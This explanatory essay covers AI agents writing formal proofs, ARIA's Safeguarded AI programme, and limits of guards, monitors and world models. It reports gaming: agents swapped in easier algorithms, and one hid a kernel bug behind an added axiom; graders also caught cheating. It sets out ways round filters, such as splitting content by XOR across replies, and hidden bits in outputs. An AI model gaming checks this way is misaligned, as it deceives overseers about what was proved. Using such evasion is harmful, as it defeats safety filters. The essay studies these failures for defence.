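GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, although it was often still writing proofs when time ran out. GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but those it failed to prove tended to depend on the same few invariants, which it never found. For a typical project, it wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof, or about 17 lines of proof per line of code. The people who verified seL4 needed about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

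The agents could also choose code that was easier to verify. Ye and colleagues examined five cases in which an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one. The agents proved all 250 specifications for their own versions, but only 201 for the original algorithms.

The most ambitious result is in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, where Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system kernel for teaching. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which is similar to seL4. The agents' proof has 1.6 million lines, about 240 for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop the method. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is less than one person-year, compared with about 20 for the proof of seL4. They found 11 bugs in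 xv6, which was not designed for verification.

Their theorem implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. The theorem covers the compiled machine code of the kernel and several programs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. It also covers the start-up code and assembly code, parts of which the seL4 proofs had to assume correct. It doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, or that one process can't obtain another's secrets. The theorem depends on a mathematical description of the processor, memory and devices, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested against an emulator, a simulated processor and a real circuit board.

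Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to guide the agents closely, and their prompts are about three times as long as their paper. The agents were good at proving a clearly specified function correct but bad at inventing abstractions and at reasoning about processes that run at the same time. When verifying the file system, for example, the agents wrote specifications about individual disk blocks until the two researchers made them describe files and directories. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. Both this project and the *Vero* test suggest that discovering invariants is still the hardest part, as it is for people who try to verify trained networks.

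Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents make a program faster and prove that the new version does the same thing as the old one. This saves people from writing a specification, but the new version keeps any bugs in the old one.

Mathematics suits the method even better, because the statement to prove is often short and many experts know what it means. Bursuc and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI system Seed-Prover and its companion geometry program solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Claude wrote its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. To rely on that proof, a person needs to read only the theorem's one-line statement and the definitions it uses.

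### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A faulty program can satisfy the bank's requirement about new accounts. A program whose balance function always returns 0 satisfies it. So does a program whose exists function always returns true, because then the requirement never applies. A program that creates the new account correctly but deletes all the others also satisfies it. To rule these programs out, the specification has to add, for example, that creating an account leaves all other balances unchanged and that a deposit raises a balance by the right amount.

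An AI can exploit such gaps without bad intent, because the trivial program is usually the easiest one to prove correct. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and a language model had mistranslated another 15% from the originals. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the AI had proved something other than what people intended.

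A proof can also depend on an unsafe axiom. Proof checkers accept axioms without proof, so an AI that is allowed to add axioms can prove anything, by adding either the desired conclusion or a contradiction, from which every statement follows. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report that during the work on xv6, an agent had to verify a function that contained a bug. The agent didn't notice the bug, and it changed the kernel's code and added an axiom that covered up the problem.

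Users can guard against this by listing the axioms behind a theorem and rejecting any that they haven't approved. Ye and colleagues automate this check. They also copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project, so that the agent can't alter the specifications, and search the work for other tricks that make a proof trivial. These checks were needed, since the grader rejected GPT-5.5's work as cheating on 14% of the specifications that the model failed.

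Ye and colleagues also let agents prove that no program could satisfy a given specification, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method finds specifications that are impossible to satisfy, but not those that require too little. The researchers still rely on people to find those by reading the specifications.

A good final theorem reduces how much people have to read. The xv6 proof contains many specifications of individual functions, most of which the agents drafted. If one of them is wrong in a way that matters, the final theorem no longer follows and the checker rejects the proof. People therefore have to study the final theorem and the description of the hardware, but can be less careful about the rest of the proof.

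### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA has tried to turn these ideas into a general way of using AI safely. Its programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, gives a budget of £59 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes how the plan has changed. She writes that the original version, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees and, by doing so, to help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper.

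The programme had three parts. The first would build the mathematical languages and proof tools, the second would develop AI systems that could use them, and the third would apply the results to areas such as energy grids and supply chains.

In November 2025, ARIA decided not to fund a separate machine-learning team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He had told colleagues he would probably select no team, and the agency's technology chief then suggested stopping immediately. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the proof tools.

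Progress in commercial models also undermined other parts of the plan. When ARIA launched its work on applications, it hoped to show developers a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA now says progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". It cancelled the second round of funding for applications such as supply chains and switched its main focus to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

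The 2026 thesis proposes using "fleets of AI agents" to produce formally verified artefacts, such as programs, chip designs and control systems, much faster than people could. Many agents would work at once on a shared database that can require a proof before it accepts a change. People couldn't read all the results, so other tools would help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples in the specifications. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications as proof search grows.

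Dalrymple's leading example is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An American military programme set a precedent by putting verified components, including seL4, into a helicopter, where they withstood attacks by professional testers. ARIA invited teams to build and verify such systems, and other teams to attack them.

So the technical part of the original plan became easier than ARIA had expected, while the political part became harder. A verified firewall would make society less vulnerable to attacks, including those by AI, but it wouldn't control what a powerful AI does elsewhere. Ammann's open questions also include how much the plan depends on the agents being aligned. The proof checker protects against false proofs, but an unreliable agent could still waste effort or suggest a misleading specification.

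### Guards and monitors

Most AI output comes without a proof, so operators often rely on filters. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, preprint, November 2026) works out when a filter can be perfect. It defines a guard as a program that reads each finished output and either blocks it or lets it pass, and a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both.

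Under the first theorem, a model that can emit any finite string has an exact guard if and only if the policy is decidable.

If an algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists. To decide whether a string $w$ is forbidden, we can run the model on each combination of prompt and random seed in turn until it produces $w$, which must happen eventually because the model can emit any string. The guard's verdict on that prompt and $w$ is the right answer, so the policy is decidable.

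If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could add a table correcting them all, and the guard with its table would be an algorithm that decides the policy. A guard that lets nothing forbidden through must therefore block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Real chatbots limit the length of their replies, so they have finitely many possible outputs and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. An exact guard always exists in this case, though finding it may be impractical.

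A monitor watches a program while it runs and can stop it before each action. Amer and colleagues show that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of bad action sequences is decidable. For this reason, monitors are often more useful than guards.

Take the rule "never writes outside this folder". By an argument like the one for Rice's theorem, no guard can tell from the text of every program whether the program will break the rule. A monitor doesn't have to predict anything. Whenever the program tries to write to a file, the monitor looks up where the file is and stops the program if the file lies outside the folder. The monitor is exact as long as it sees every attempt, can stop it in time and identifies the location correctly. (A link inside the folder may point to a file elsewhere.)

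Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved something similar for xv6. They added a sandbox that blocks certain requests to the kernel, such as opening or deleting files. Their theorem guarantees that a program in the sandbox can change only files that are already open to it. This holds for any program, including one that an untrusted AI wrote. But the program can still print anything, including a fake command prompt identical to the real one.

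"Never gives harmful advice" is a rule about content, so a monitor has the same difficulty as a guard. Sending a message is an ordinary action, and whether it does harm depends on its content and what the reader does next. Amer and colleagues consider an idealised reader who carries out any program described in a message, with unlimited time and memory. No algorithm can determine, for every message, whether this reader will do something harmful. People don't read messages this way, and Amer and colleagues stress that the result isn't a theorem about persuasion. For human readers, the more basic problem is that nobody has defined harmful advice precisely enough to settle which messages contain it.

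| Rule | Is exact enforcement possible? |
|---|---|
| Never output a phrase from this list | Yes, with a guard |
| Never state a falsehood about whole-number arithmetic | No, if the model can emit any string |
| Never output a program that would write outside this folder | No, if the model can emit any program |
| Never write outside this folder while running | Yes, with a monitor that sees and can stop every write |
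| Never send a message that would lead the idealised reader to do harm | No, with either a guard or a monitor |

The theorems don't establish how often a guard will be wrong in practice. A guard that is wrong about infinitely many strings may still make mistakes extremely rarely. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite list of strings contains more than 99.9% of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted strings on that list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through, and on average it would wrongly block fewer than one output in 1,000. Such a guard exists even if the policy is undecidable, but there is no general method for constructing it, because that requires knowing which strings on the list are permitted.

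A low average error rate also offers little protection against attackers. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ the smallest loss this causes. The expected loss per use is then at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs at least £1 million, the expected loss is at least £500 per use, even if the guard makes almost no mistakes with other users.

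For rules about meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and kind of attacker, instead of promising that the model will never break the rule. Testers can then estimate the rate by sampling, within the usual limits of samples. There may also be no fast way to filter well. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that efficient filters can't reliably separate harmful from harmless prompts or outputs for every language model.

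### Competing with machine learning

Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He is happy to use software where it does better, but he expects a "residual" of tasks for which people will keep using neural networks, and somebody will have to deal with their risks.

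The residual should shrink if Tegmark's conjecture about more intelligent systems is right. His group is also working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal. Hatfield-Dodds's objection has little force for Signal, because the verified version competes with ordinary software rather than a neural network. In such cases, the main question is whether verified code is fast enough. The agents in the *Vero* test sometimes gave up efficiency to make a proof easier, but the work on verified optimisation suggests that agents can recover some of the speed afterwards.

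The more convincing reply is to keep the neural network and check its actions. Ammann describes systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that the whole system is safe. For instance, a network could be the main controller for part of a power grid, and the backup would take over whenever the monitor detected that a limit was at risk. The network's performance suffers only when the backup takes over. This works if people can express the danger as limits on actions, as they can for voltages and temperatures. It doesn't help with a network that reads medical scans, where the danger is a wrong diagnosis.

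Hatfield-Dodds also considers "tool AI", which only answers questions or writes software, to be unstable. Someone can turn the tool into an agent by running a loop that asks it what a robot should do next and has it write the answer as commands. A monitor on the robot would still check every command, whatever sent it, so the argument doesn't rule out checks on actions. But the checks have to be at the point where actions take effect, and the person who builds the loop may not install them.

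The value of checking outputs therefore depends on what share of AI's work can be checked this way, which is hard to estimate. An output qualifies if it is a formal object, such as a proof, a program or a command to a machine, and if somebody can state precisely what makes it acceptable. Nearly all of mathematics and a good part of software qualify. Amrollahi and colleagues took six real bugs that programmers had already fixed and wrote specifications that distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code, which the projects' own tests couldn't do. Knowing what the bugs were must have made this easier. They also point out that 17% of the tasks in SWE-Bench, a popular test of AI programmers, come from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, where correctness has an exact definition.

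Few programs are defined precisely enough to be proved correct in full. The owner of an online shop can ask for a proof that the software never charges a customer twice, but not that its pages are pleasant to use. Teaching, translation and advice mostly can't be checked by proof, although parts of them may be. An AI that recommends a drug could prove that the dose is below the official limit for the patient's weight, but not that it has chosen the right drug.

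## From a proof about symbols to safety in the world

A proof that a recommended drug dose stays below the official limit someone entered in a table can't show that the limit is right, or that the scales were working when a nurse weighed the patient. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four layers: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof connects the specification to the implementation, and people have to deal with the gaps on either side in some other way. The 2025 post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, which is sympathetic to formal methods, makes the same distinction.

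### Writing down "does not help anyone make a weapon"

Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never helps anyone make a weapon. Write $N(x)$ for the reply to prompt $x$, and ignore the randomness. The simplest formula uses a set $B$ of forbidden texts:

$$\forall x\;\; N(x)\notin B.$$

If $B$ is a list, a filter can enforce this exactly. But a model can paraphrase a recipe, translate it or turn it into a short story without changing what it tells the reader to do. $B$ would have to contain every text with that meaning, and nobody has a formula for that. The developer could train a classifier to recognise the meaning and put the classifier into the formula, but the theorem would then be about the classifier's scores rather than the meaning itself.

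A second attempt ignores the wording and looks at the effect. Let $q_r(y)$ be the probability that reader $r$ builds a weapon after reading $y$, and $q_r(\varnothing)$ the probability if $r$ reads nothing. The requirement becomes

$$q_r(N(x))-q_r(\varnothing)\le\delta\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every reader } r.$$

This is closer to what people mean by "help", but it depends on what the reader already knows. The hint "try a lower temperature" is useless to nearly everyone, but it could be the one thing a skilled chemist was missing. If $r$ ranges over all conceivable readers, almost any fact of chemistry is the only fact some reader lacks, so the model couldn't teach chemistry at all. If $r$ is an average reader, the formula permits the hint that helps the chemist. The formula could refer to the model's actual users instead, but someone would have to know what each of them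 knows and work out $q$.

Even with a perfect $q$, harmless parts can combine. Let $m$ be the recipe written as a string of bits, and let $k$ be a random string of the same length. Suppose the model's first reply is $k$ and its second is $k\oplus m$, which is $m$ with a bit flipped wherever $k$ has a 1. Each reply on its own is a uniformly random string and reveals nothing about the recipe, so neither changes $q$. But anyone who has both can compute

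$$k\oplus(k\oplus m)=m.$$

A person can do this without cryptography by asking ten ordinary questions from ten accounts, or by putting half of them to another company's model. The specification would therefore have to cover everything the person learns from any source, and a single developer can't prove anything about all of those sources.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the broader programme mentioned earlier, uses a chatbot that gives harmful advice as an example of a hard case. The paper considers requiring only that the AI never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but this needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable stand-in for harm may track actual harm in normal use but stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the stand-in. Learning the requirement from examples of human choices has a similar weakness,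 because most sources of data fit several requirements, however much data there is.

Sometimes the requirement is easier to state for the whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but engineers can require that a car not hit anything.

Purely mathematical specifications can also be wrong. In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library. Two were in the library's mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys, and the third was in a correctness proof that the documentation described as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public quarrel with the library's developers, who had just written that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. If the report is right, experts made mistakes in translating a precise definition into formal language, and words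 like "help" and "weapon" don't have a precise definition to translate.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues try to include an AI system's surroundings in the mathematics, using a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does.

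The world model makes it possible to state requirements about outcomes, such as "no transformer overheats". Proving that requires a description of how transformers heat up, whereas "the controller never requests more than 100 volts" concerns only the controller's output. The AI itself can remain a black box if the verifier checks its proposed actions.

The framework ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

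| Component | Low on the scale | In between | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks interpret some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
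| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that also use the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 8 is a search that can measure, after a limited time, how much it has left uncovered, and level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure. On the world-model scale, the proof about the clamp function corresponds to level 5, because it holds whatever surrounds the program, though it implies nothing about those surroundings. Level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. A single system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

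Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complicated surroundings, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write the world model as a program that people can inspect, or keeping many candidate theories and weighting them by how well they fit the data. The second method is meant to prevent confident but wrong predictions in new situations. To model people, they suggest using a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set.

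A guarantee of this kind can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. If a policy provably meets the specification for $n$ steps according to the model, then in the real world

$$\Pr[\text{the specification holds for } n \text{ steps}]\ge(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, the bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in 28 hours. The framework therefore works better over short periods. Operators would approve a system for a limited time, then verify it again or shut it down.

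The proof doesn't supply $\varepsilon$. To limit failures to one in a million per hour, this controller would need an $\varepsilon$ of about $2.8\times10^{-11}$. By the rule of three, supporting that figure by observation alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure, which is 340 years for one controller or four months for a fleet of 1,000. That evidence would cover only ordinary conditions, not the deliberate search for flaws in the model that Omohundro warned about in 2013.

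### Mars landers and braking distances

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI any time soon. The first of the five limitations he lists is that proofs are about symbols. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to prove that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The proof didn't cover the descent itself or a short circuit in the computer. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Based on those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

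Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, accepts that a guarantee only concerns a model of the world, but replies that the model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model in which a temperature is only required to stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the actual temperature is 20 degrees or 49. This is overapproximation again, applied to the world instead of a program.

Braking is a good example. A car travels at speed $v$, its brakes respond after a delay $\tau$, and it then slows down at rate $a$. It needs a distance of

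$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a rate of 8 m/s², that is 31 metres. Nobody knows these numbers exactly in advance, so the world model gives limits instead. Suppose the speedometer shows 20 and may be wrong by 0.5, the delay is at most 0.5 seconds, and the car slows down by at least 4 m/s², as it might with worn tyres on a wet road. The distance grows with $v$ and $\tau$ and shrinks as $a$ grows, so no combination can be worse than

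$$20.5\times0.5+\frac{20.5^2}{2\times4}\approx 62.8\text{ metres}.$$

A car that keeps 63 metres from a stationary obstacle can therefore stop in every case the model allows. The proof doesn't depend on knowing the road's true friction, but the gap is twice as long as the car usually needs.

On ice the car may decelerate at only 1.5 m/s², and then it needs 150 metres to stop. The theorem is still true, but the car hits the obstacle. Ammann proposes runtime monitoring for such cases, which compares sensor measurements with what the model allows and switches to a more cautious mode if they disagree. A monitor that measures friction only during hard braking will detect the ice when the car already needs to stop, so it needs an earlier sign, such as wheels that slip under gentle braking. Even then, the car would have to slow to about 13 metres per second before it could stop within 63 metres,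 and slowing to that speed on ice takes another 84 metres, so the monitor helps only if the road stays clear long enough for the car to slow down.

Ammann's backup controller works for a car as well as for a power grid. A neural network drives, and every tenth of a second a small program checks whether the backup could still stop the car after whatever the network does next. If the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s², then in that time it travels at most 2.1 metres and reaches at most 20.8 m/s, from which it needs at most 64.5 metres to stop. So the network can stay in control as long as the gap is at least 67 metres. The program checks only a step or two ahead. The driving example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* works similarly, with monitors that test the model's assumptions and a backup that has to meet fewer requirements.

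Dickson is right that no theorem covers the road itself, but engineers have long relied on models with safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. But an adversary, unlike a river, can deliberately target a bridge's weakest point. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Omohundro observes that an adversary could tamper with the manufacture of steel beams so that the engineers' assumptions about steel no longer hold. He wants formal models to include such attacks, which requires someone to anticipate them.

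People's behaviour is harder to bound than that of tyres. Suppose the world model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead at any time. With the same limits on braking, the car must never drive faster than about 26 km/h past parked vans. If the pedestrian can appear at any distance, the car can't move at all. An overapproximation that includes every possibility is easy to write down, but it often rules out all useful behaviour.

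### Which DNA is safe to make

Dickson's second limitation is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. He discusses machines that make DNA to order, and argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and an entire human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving DNA safe for humans would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

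Some defenders of the framework complain that Dickson attacks a much broader claim than it makes, and they are partly right. Dalrymple and colleagues mention "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which requires a list of pathogens but no simulated bodies. But Dickson's objection does apply to another of their examples, from which he quotes. It describes an AI that can verify, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful applications stays below a stated bound, using "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" as its world model.

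Omohundro has since said that his proposal with Tegmark was the narrow kind. A biosafety board would draw up a list $W$ of permitted sequences, and the proof would concern only the machine:

$$\forall s\;\;\big(\text{the machine makes } s\;\Rightarrow\; s\in W\big).$$

This formula contains no biology, which is all left to the board's decisions, and nobody proves those correct. Proving the formula for the machine's software looks feasible with current methods, but preventing tampering with the hardware is harder. If $W$ contains short fragments that a laboratory can join together, the board also has to consider combinations. A strict list also hinders research, since new sequences aren't on it. Hatfield-Dodds suggests that supporters try, as an exercise, to specify safety for a biology laboratory without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to alter wild populations.

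Ammann proposes an intermediate test, which compares each of a virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would take far less work than simulating a body. She says it is still too hard for current methods. It would need a guaranteed limit on how two proteins can interact, and a prediction that is usually right isn't enough. The test also covers only infection, while the specification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes toxic chemicals.

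Dalrymple and colleagues also have a general answer to the objection that the world is too complicated. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker's AI can succeed with a good model of a single route, while a defender needs to know about all of them. The attacker's model may also be a neural network that nobody can inspect.

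They argue more convincingly that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people read those assumptions.

### Starting conditions, help from AI, and the machine in the room

Dickson's third limitation is that even a perfect model needs data that nobody can collect. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes.

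Ammann answers that this matters only if the predictions have to be exact. The braking proof started from ranges of conditions, which are much easier to establish than a complete measurement. But a range stays useful only if it doesn't grow too quickly. If a process doubles every error at each step, an uncertainty of one millimetre becomes more than 1,000 kilometres after 30 steps. Errors in predicting the weather grow like this over long enough periods, though errors in predicting braking don't. Ammann grants that the framework suits areas that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate.

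His fourth limitation is that help from AI will come too late. He accepts that AI is likely to get better at finding proofs, but he sees little evidence that it will write accurate models of physics or biology. Experts have spent millions of hours on those models. He argues that an artificial general intelligence only as good as an expert wouldn't obviously finish the job, and that waiting for something much better means waiting until the danger has arrived. Ammann expects AI to help sooner, as an assistant that drafts parts of a model, looks for contradictions and shows people surprising consequences of what they have written. People would still audit the result, because an AI that wrote the whole model could introduce errors, by accident or on purpose.

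Events since 2024 have supported Ammann's view on proofs and programs, as the verified xv6 kernel shows. That project's description of the hardware was a world model of a sort, but people had designed that hardware and written manuals for it, which is not true of the immune system. The claim that AI will be able to write models of biology or society is still mostly a forecast. To get this help safely, Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world and has less scope to seek power. Such an AI might be very good at finding proofs, but it would be no use for writing a world model.

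The fifth limitation is that people can't easily confirm that the machine they are using is the one described in the proof. A buyer may receive a correct proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make smallpox. To know that the proof applies to their machine, the buyer would have to check its circuit boards for defects and hidden additions, perhaps by taking it apart. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept and would create security risks.

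Ammann's answer is cryptography. A machine could sign a statement that it is running the software described in the proof, much as a proof of inference ties a reply to a published model. The hardware that holds the signing key has to resist tampering, and she agrees that people need to be able to trust it. Inspections are therefore still necessary, though perhaps only of a few secure components and the factory that makes them. Aircraft safety ordinarily works this way, with passengers relying on others to verify the engine. But this arrangement falls well short of a proof that people can check without having to trust anyone else.

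### Closed domains and open ones

Hatfield-Dodds has a more basic objection to world models. In his talk he says they move the problem rather than solve it, since somebody now has to convince him that the model matches the real world. He would prefer people to spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Replacing one question with another is worthwhile if the new question is easier to answer. In the braking example, "will this network ever hit a stationary obstacle?" became "does the car always slow down by at least 4 m/s²?", and a test driver can collect evidence about that. For DNA, the whitelist replaced a question about all of biology with one about a machine and a list. For the chatbot, the new question is how every possible reader will respond to every possible reply, which is harder than the original.

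In a later response to Ammann, he objects that advocates switch between closed and open domains. They argue that the approach is feasible by talking about well-understood, closed domains and excluding things like natural language, but they argue that it is important because the world needs rigorous guarantees for current or near-future AI, most of which works in open domains. He adds that different people often make the two arguments, but he finds this no less frustrating. He likes runtime monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee.

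The remark about monitoring is too hasty. The guarantee is that the car can stop if the model is right, and a monitor checks whether it is. The remark does count against people who promise more, such as Tegmark, who wanted to make harm physically impossible.

The complaint about the two domains is harder to answer, and Ammann's position gives it some support. She writes that the framework is for AI too dangerous to interact with directly, partly because such AI might model and exploit human psychology. But she also writes that the framework isn't promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Another commenter, who broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

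It is easy to write a world model that is certainly sound by allowing a person to do anything at all after reading a message. Such a model works for a railway with automatic brakes, because the train stops at a red signal whatever the driver does. But it is useless if the danger is that the AI talks somebody into causing harm, because under this model any message might do so and the verifier has to reject them all. A useful model would have to rule out some reactions with certainty for everyone, including people who are ill, desperate or drunk, and no psychologist can currently supply one.

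Ammann instead proposes avoiding the question by limiting what the AI can communicate. Suppose an AI has to produce a schedule for a power grid, and it must prove both that the schedule is correct and that no other schedule would be. Its only choice is then whether to answer, which can carry at most one bit of hidden information. If a million schedules were acceptable, the choice among them could carry about 20 bits, or roughly four letters. That is too little for much persuasion, although daily schedules would add up to about 900 bytes over a year. This approach works for power grids, but it doesn't help with advice, teaching or conversation, where people want the AI to choose its words.

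The two sides disagree less about what is feasible than their rhetoric suggests. Ammann claims that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that securing infrastructure would make a rogue AI less dangerous even if nobody could verify the AI itself. Hatfield-Dodds supports the research but wants to see a working demonstration before he believes the larger claims.

### Demonstrations, and a bet about a lock

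The best candidate for such a demonstration was the British programme described in the last section. ARIA originally planned for it to end with a gatekeeper working in at least one narrow domain, where AI would have to improve both performance and robustness. ARIA has since changed course, though its revised plan still lists controlling physical systems as a possible application. No public result of 2025 or 2026 seems to combine a powerful AI, a world model of a complicated physical setting and a proof that held up in use. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation, with the soft rubber of the bat represented by three extra springs. The robot won some of its matches against people, so a crude model can be good enough to act on, but nobody had proved a limit on the model's errors.

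The $10,000 bet is about a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Although a lock is a small, closed system, the discussion of the bet's terms soon turned to specifications. One commenter asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Another replied that defining "pick" is a large part of the task, so an arbiter should judge the definition once there is a proof. The two sides agreed that the design must allow at least a thousand different keys, all provably secure, and that the people trying to pick the lock may study it in advance. If it is unclear whether anybody made the locks, or if no expert seriously tries to pick one, each side gives half its stake to charity.

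Omohundro thinks such a lock is possible. In ordinary locks, the part that senses the shape of the key also checks it, and lock-pickers exploit the feedback. He would separate sensing from checking, so that nothing an attacker can reach depends on the correct key. A proof would still need a physical model of how the parts move and what an attacker can sense from outside.

In May 2026, Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covered the defeat of a lock billed as "unpickable". Nothing suggests that its design came with a formal proof, so it has no bearing on the bet. But Hackaday's readers had much the same argument as the AI researchers. One held that any working lock must differ internally in some way that a good enough instrument could detect from outside. Another answered that unpickable locks exist if the attacker's effort is limited.

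The deadline is the end of December 2026, and no verified design seems to have appeared. If none appears by then, Hatfield-Dodds will win. His win would be weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since apparently nobody has tried to build one, but he also predicted that nobody would try.
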